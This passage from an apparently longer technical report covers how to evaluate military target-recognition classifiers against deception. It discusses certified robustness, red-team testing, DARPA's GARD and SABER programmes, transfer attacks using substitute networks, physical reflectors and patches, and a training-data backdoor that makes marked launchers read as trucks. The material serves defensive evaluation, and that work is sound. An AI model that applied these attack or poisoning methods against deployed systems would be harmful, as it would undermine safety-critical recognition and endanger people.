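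Certified accuracy can also help a buyer choose between classifiers, if each is tested with the same norm, radius, images and verifier. The ranking is informative about robustness to small, widespread changes, and perhaps to image shifts, which L∞ training also made easier to certify in the study by Balunović and colleagues. For reflectors, the retraining results of Peng and colleagues suggest that the ranking can favor the network that is less robust to them.

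Whether certificates lower total risk depends on how much the training for them raises the error rate elsewhere. In the example at the start of this section, halving the error rate in ordinary scenes would reduce the risk from 0.214 to 0.207. If the same training also added two percentage points to the error rate under unusual conditions and deception, the risk would rise to 0.217, slightly above the original 0.214.

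## What testing must add to a certificate

An evaluator must still measure how often the classifier errs under unusual conditions and under deliberate deception, because the risk estimate needs both rates and a norm-ball certificate provides neither. Zhou and colleagues expect a robust radar recognition system to cope with changes of pose, moving parts, speckle, occlusion, adversarial perturbations and jamming. Of these, a certificate covers only adversarial perturbations, and only small ones.

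### Tests under unusual conditions

The standard MSTAR test is easy partly because the radar's depression angle hardly changes. On flat ground, an object of height *h* casts a radar shadow of length h / tan θ, where θ is the depression angle. The table gives the shadow length for a tank 2.4 metres high.

| Depression angle | Shadow length | Compared with 17° |
|---|---|---|
| 17° (training) | 7.9 m | – |
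| 15° (standard test) | 9.0 m | 14% longer |
| 30° | 4.2 m | 47% shorter |
| 45° | 2.4 m | 69% shorter |

Raising the depression angle from 17° to 30° shortens the target's radar shadow by nearly four metres. The pixels in that strip change from almost black to the brightness of the surrounding grass. This change puts the chip far outside any ball that a verifier is likely to certify around the 17° image, so the certificate no longer applies, even though nobody has tried to deceive the radar. The evaluator needs images recorded at 30° to find out how the classifier performs at that angle.

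A classifier may also fail only under certain combinations of conditions. Four backgrounds, three depression angles, three variants, three degrees of concealment and two turret positions make 216 scenes for each class of vehicle. A well-chosen set of 12 scenes can include every pair of settings at least once, such as each variant on each background. This set could expose a failure that occurs with one variant on one background, but it might miss one that occurs only when three settings coincide. The test vehicles should not appear in the training data, or the network may recognise the individual vehicle and not the class.

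The evaluator should also run the verifier on these images and report certified accuracy separately for each condition. Certified accuracy measured on ordinary images may not hold for unusual ones, as Sun and colleagues found with photographs altered by fog and snow. Averaging across conditions can also mislead. If certified accuracy is 90% in the open and 40% under trees, the average of 65% describes neither condition.

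When no measured images of an opponent's vehicle exist, developers train on simulated ones. The simulation may be uncertain, for instance because they have only a few photographs of the vehicle. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues, 2025) tests how such uncertainty affects recognition by randomly moving the corner points of the computer model used to simulate the radar images. It also varies the mix of measured and simulated images in training. The target was SLICY, an MSTAR test object made of simple reflecting shapes, so the results may not carry over directly to a tank.

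A certificate computed on a simulated chip has a similar weakness, because the measured image of the same vehicle may lie outside the ball. The public dataset SAMPLE pairs measured radar images with simulated images of the same targets, so an evaluator can count how many measured images lie within the certified radius of their simulated counterparts. Speckle alone would probably keep that number close to zero.

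### Tests by people trying to defeat the system

Testing for deception requires a red team, a group that plays the opponent. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) notes in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of attacks on AI were done in laboratories. The researchers controlled the data and had access to the network's internals, so their results may not show how well the attacks would work in military operations.

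A physical red-team test of an ATR system needs real vehicles, the sensor the system uses in service, and deceptions designed by people who know the classifier. Real vehicles produce the echoes between reflector and hull that simulations leave out. The sensor applies its own gain, exposure and preprocessing. The designers need to know the classifier because, in the simulation by Lemeire and colleagues, optimised reflectors fooled a network far more often than randomly placed ones.

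The test also needs controls. Suppose a red team records a vehicle on 20 passes without deception, 20 with randomly arranged panels and 20 with an optimised arrangement of the same panels. The classifier names the vehicle correctly on 19, 16 and 8 passes. The drop from 19 to 16 may come from covering the vehicle with anything at all, and the further drop to 8 from optimising the arrangement. With only 20 passes in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the last result runs from 19% to 64%, and it would be wider if the passes were not independent.

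It is harder to decide how much the red team should know about the classifier. In white-box tests the attackers have the network and all its weights, and in black-box tests they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. DARPA plans to use both, along with grey-box and hidden-box tests, in its current field programme, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Grey-box usually means partial knowledge, and hidden-box presumably means the attackers cannot query the system at all.

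*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied an opponent that has neither the classifier nor any measured radar images. The opponent knows its own vehicles well enough to simulate images of them. It can train a substitute network on those images and design an attack against it that may also fool the real classifier. The best attacks fooled eleven classifiers about 40% of the time on average, compared with about 80% when the opponent had measured images for training.

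These attacks changed pixels digitally by up to 16/255, or 1.9 dB on a 30 dB scale, so the rates do not predict how often a physical object placed in a field would fool the classifier. They suggest that keeping the classifier secret reduces the danger but does not remove it. An evaluator therefore needs one test with limited access to the classifier, to estimate the present risk, and one with full access, because an opponent may capture a drone carrying it.

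### What GARD concluded about small perturbations

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) set out to build defences against deliberately altered inputs. According to The Debrief, the programme was meant to help advanced targeting systems, among others, and low-tech tricks can make these systems mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

In its original call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA describes training against small, size-bounded changes as a powerful approach because it is designed to resist any attack algorithm that produces such changes. The call adds that the defence works only in the metric the developer chose, and that attacks in other metrics still get through. A norm-ball certificate has the same strength and limit. DARPA also considered physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems"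 because they bypass defences that protect the image only after it has entered the computer.

This was the programme's premise, and a limited search in 2026 found no final report that confirms or revises it. The published products are mainly tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; a toolbox of attacks and defences for developers; and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches against object detectors. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that DARPA had handed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer shows that DARPA thought the technology worth using, but not how well it protects a fielded system.

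In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, says that no single defence is likely to be "perfect forever". He compares the problem to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. His remedy is a shared set of tools that lets developers adopt new defences quickly.

Two features of GARD's design limit what it could show about ATR. It planned to test defences on still images, audio and video, with infrared as a possible later addition, so its results would apply more to cameras than to radar. The programme also relied only on published attacks and barred its researchers from developing new ones. Defences are easier to compare when each can be tested against the same attacks, but real opponents can also develop their own.

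### What SABER has reported about fielded systems

SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025, takes the opposite approach and pays red teams to attack existing military systems in the field. DARPA's *SABER* gives the reason: nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems remained largely unknown. (This can only refer to what DARPA was able to disclose.)

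The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes earlier research as giving "a large upper bound" on how effective attacks could be. That is reasonable for a particular attack, since a patch in the field must work despite glare, weather and an unfavourable angle. The bound is less reliable as a limit on what an opponent could do, because the opponent may find a better attack than the published ones or combine a patch with an intrusion into the computers that train the network. SABER is meant to test such combinations.

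Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, outlines two exercises. The first targets a self-driving ground vehicle and the second an autonomous drone. Each lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The first experiment measures what existing attack tools can do, and the later ones should improve on that baseline by 10%, 20% and 40%. The measure of improvement is

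R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the normalized time and cost of preparing the attack, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 kilometres per hour, so P is 0.6, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 1/0.5 = 2. If the red team reduces C to 0.1, R rises by 25% to 1/0.4 = 2.5, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

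R therefore measures the red team more than the system, and a buyer would need to see P separately. For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides also give the mission failure rate as the quantity measured under attack. A better attack raises that rate, which would lower R, so the formula probably needs the success rate under attack instead.

Neither exercise measures misidentification directly. The ground vehicle is scored on its average speed, and the drone on whether it completes its mission, which may be reconnaissance or a strike. A drone could fail its mission by losing its way, for example, without misidentifying anything. The presentation does include a hypothetical example of decoys and camouflage used against an infrared target recognition system, and the call for proposals lists target recognition as a task of interest.

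A limited search in 2026 found no published SABER results. Contracts were still being announced that year. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported one in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May that includes taking part in field tests. Detailed results may never appear, because the programme is classified Secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

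### Test guidance for military AI

The US Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook divides its established process for testing cybersecurity into six phases. Testers first work out the security requirements and possible points of attack. They then look for weaknesses with the developers and test the system against simulated attacks during development. Finally, they conduct a cooperative penetration test and an adversarial assessment, in which a red team acts as the opponent.

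AI had no equivalent in March 2025, according to Bastian's presentation, which states that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams. He proposed the same six phases for AI. He described the lack of guidelines while asking for proposals to fix it, and official guidance may have changed since. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees such tests for the Pentagon, is a SABER partner, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, so official testing could adopt the programme's methods.

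None of the six phases is a formal proof. A certificate would fit best in the early phases, when testers and developers are looking for weaknesses together, because a verifier needs the network's weights and a set of images but no vehicles or aircraft. Testers could then skip further tests of a particular kind of small perturbation on the certified images. They would still need the adversarial assessment, because the red team may attack the detector, the data link or the operator's understanding of the display.

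### A claim that an evaluator could defend

Suppose a developer has verified a radar classifier on 500 chips. An evaluator could defend the following claim about the invented results:

> Version 4.2 of the classifier correctly classified 460 of 500 test chips, using fixed preprocessing that maps a 30 dB range to pixel values from 0 to 1. For 412 of the 460 (82.4% of the test set), the verifier proved that changing any number of pixels by up to 1/255 each cannot change the predicted class. The chips show 50 vehicles that were not in the training data, with ten chips per vehicle, at depression angles from 15° to 30°. For similar vehicles and conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the certified share is about 77% to 87%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between chips of the same vehicle.

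A sales brochure might shorten this to:

> The ATR system has a certified robustness of 82% against adversarial attack.

The next table shows what each omission changes.

| Detail in the full claim | What a reader of the short claim could wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | The proofs still hold after the developer retrains the network |
| The classifier | The proofs also cover the detector and the reject step |
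| Fixed preprocessing over 30 dB | The proofs hold for any scaling, including one that depends on the brightest pixel |
| Up to 1/255 in each pixel | The proofs cover reflectors, patches and decoys |
| 412 of 500 test chips | An attack has an 18% chance of success |
| 50 vehicles at 15° to 30° | The figure applies to every vehicle and viewing angle |
| Confidence interval | The figure is exact |

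The 82.4% figure is probably the easiest part to misread. It doesn't limit how often perturbations larger than 1/255 can succeed. A reflector could fool the classifier on all 500 chips, and the proofs and the percentage would still be correct. The other 88 chips are also not necessarily all vulnerable. In this example, the classifier was wrong about 40 of them before any change, the verifier found counterexamples for 20, and it ran out of time on 28.

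The evaluator should also record the verifier's version, in case someone later finds an error in it. The evaluator should then run the deployed program on the 500 chips to confirm that it gives the same classes. That check will catch a wrong file or a different scaling, but not every small numerical difference.

Even a carefully worded certificate claim does not rule out a backdoor. Bastian lists eight points where an opponent could attack an AI system, and several of them involve its training. An opponent who can tamper with the training data might add images of launchers with a particular mark and label them as trucks. The network could then learn to call any launcher with that mark a truck, while still classifying unmarked launchers correctly. If the mark changes a few pixels by more than the certified radius, the certificates for unmarked chips can all still be valid. Evidence against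 such a backdoor has to come from elsewhere, such as controls on who can edit the training data.

### Which test suits which deception

The following table matches each deception to a test that addresses it. The last column gives the main question that even a well-run test leaves open.

| Deception | Test | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Corner reflectors | Fly the radar past vehicles with no reflectors, random ones and optimised ones, from several directions | Whether another arrangement would work |
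| Jamming | Transmit false signals on a test range while the radar forms its images | The effect of signals the team did not try |
| Patches and paint | Film full-size vehicles from operational distances in different light and weather | Whether another pattern would work |
| Heated or insulated panels | Record the vehicle from a cold start until it is fully warm, by day and night | Performance in other climates or with other materials |
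| Nets and vegetation | Have several crews conceal the vehicles, and run the detector as well as the classifier | How a crew with different materials would do it |
| Dummy vehicles | Mix dummies with real vehicles and count both kinds of error | Whether the system would reject the next dummy |
| Tampering with data | Let a red team try to alter training data and images in transit | Whether an intruder could find another way in |

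Testing the whole chain, including the detector, matters most for nets and dummies. If testers give the classifier hand-cut chips, they will not find out when the detector misses a vehicle under a net. Tests with dummies must also include real vehicles, because a system that rejects everything will reject every dummy. Ideally, the operators do not know which objects are real.

Each of these tests samples a few deceptions, and the usual statistics are misleading when the opponent does not choose at random. Suppose 5% of the reflector arrangements a crew could build would fool the classifier. A red team that tries 30 random arrangements has a 21% chance of finding none that works. An opponent with a copy of the classifier could simulate 100 random arrangements and, if the simulation is accurate, would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. The opponent could then use that arrangement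 on every vehicle.

A skilled red team searches for deceptions as an opponent would, so its failure to find one that works is better evidence than the failure of 30 randomly chosen deceptions. How much better depends on the team's time, skill and access to the classifier. None of these converts neatly into a confidence level, so the evaluator should report all three with the result. If the red team succeeds and the developer retrains the network on the deceptions that worked, the next test needs new ones, preferably from a different team.
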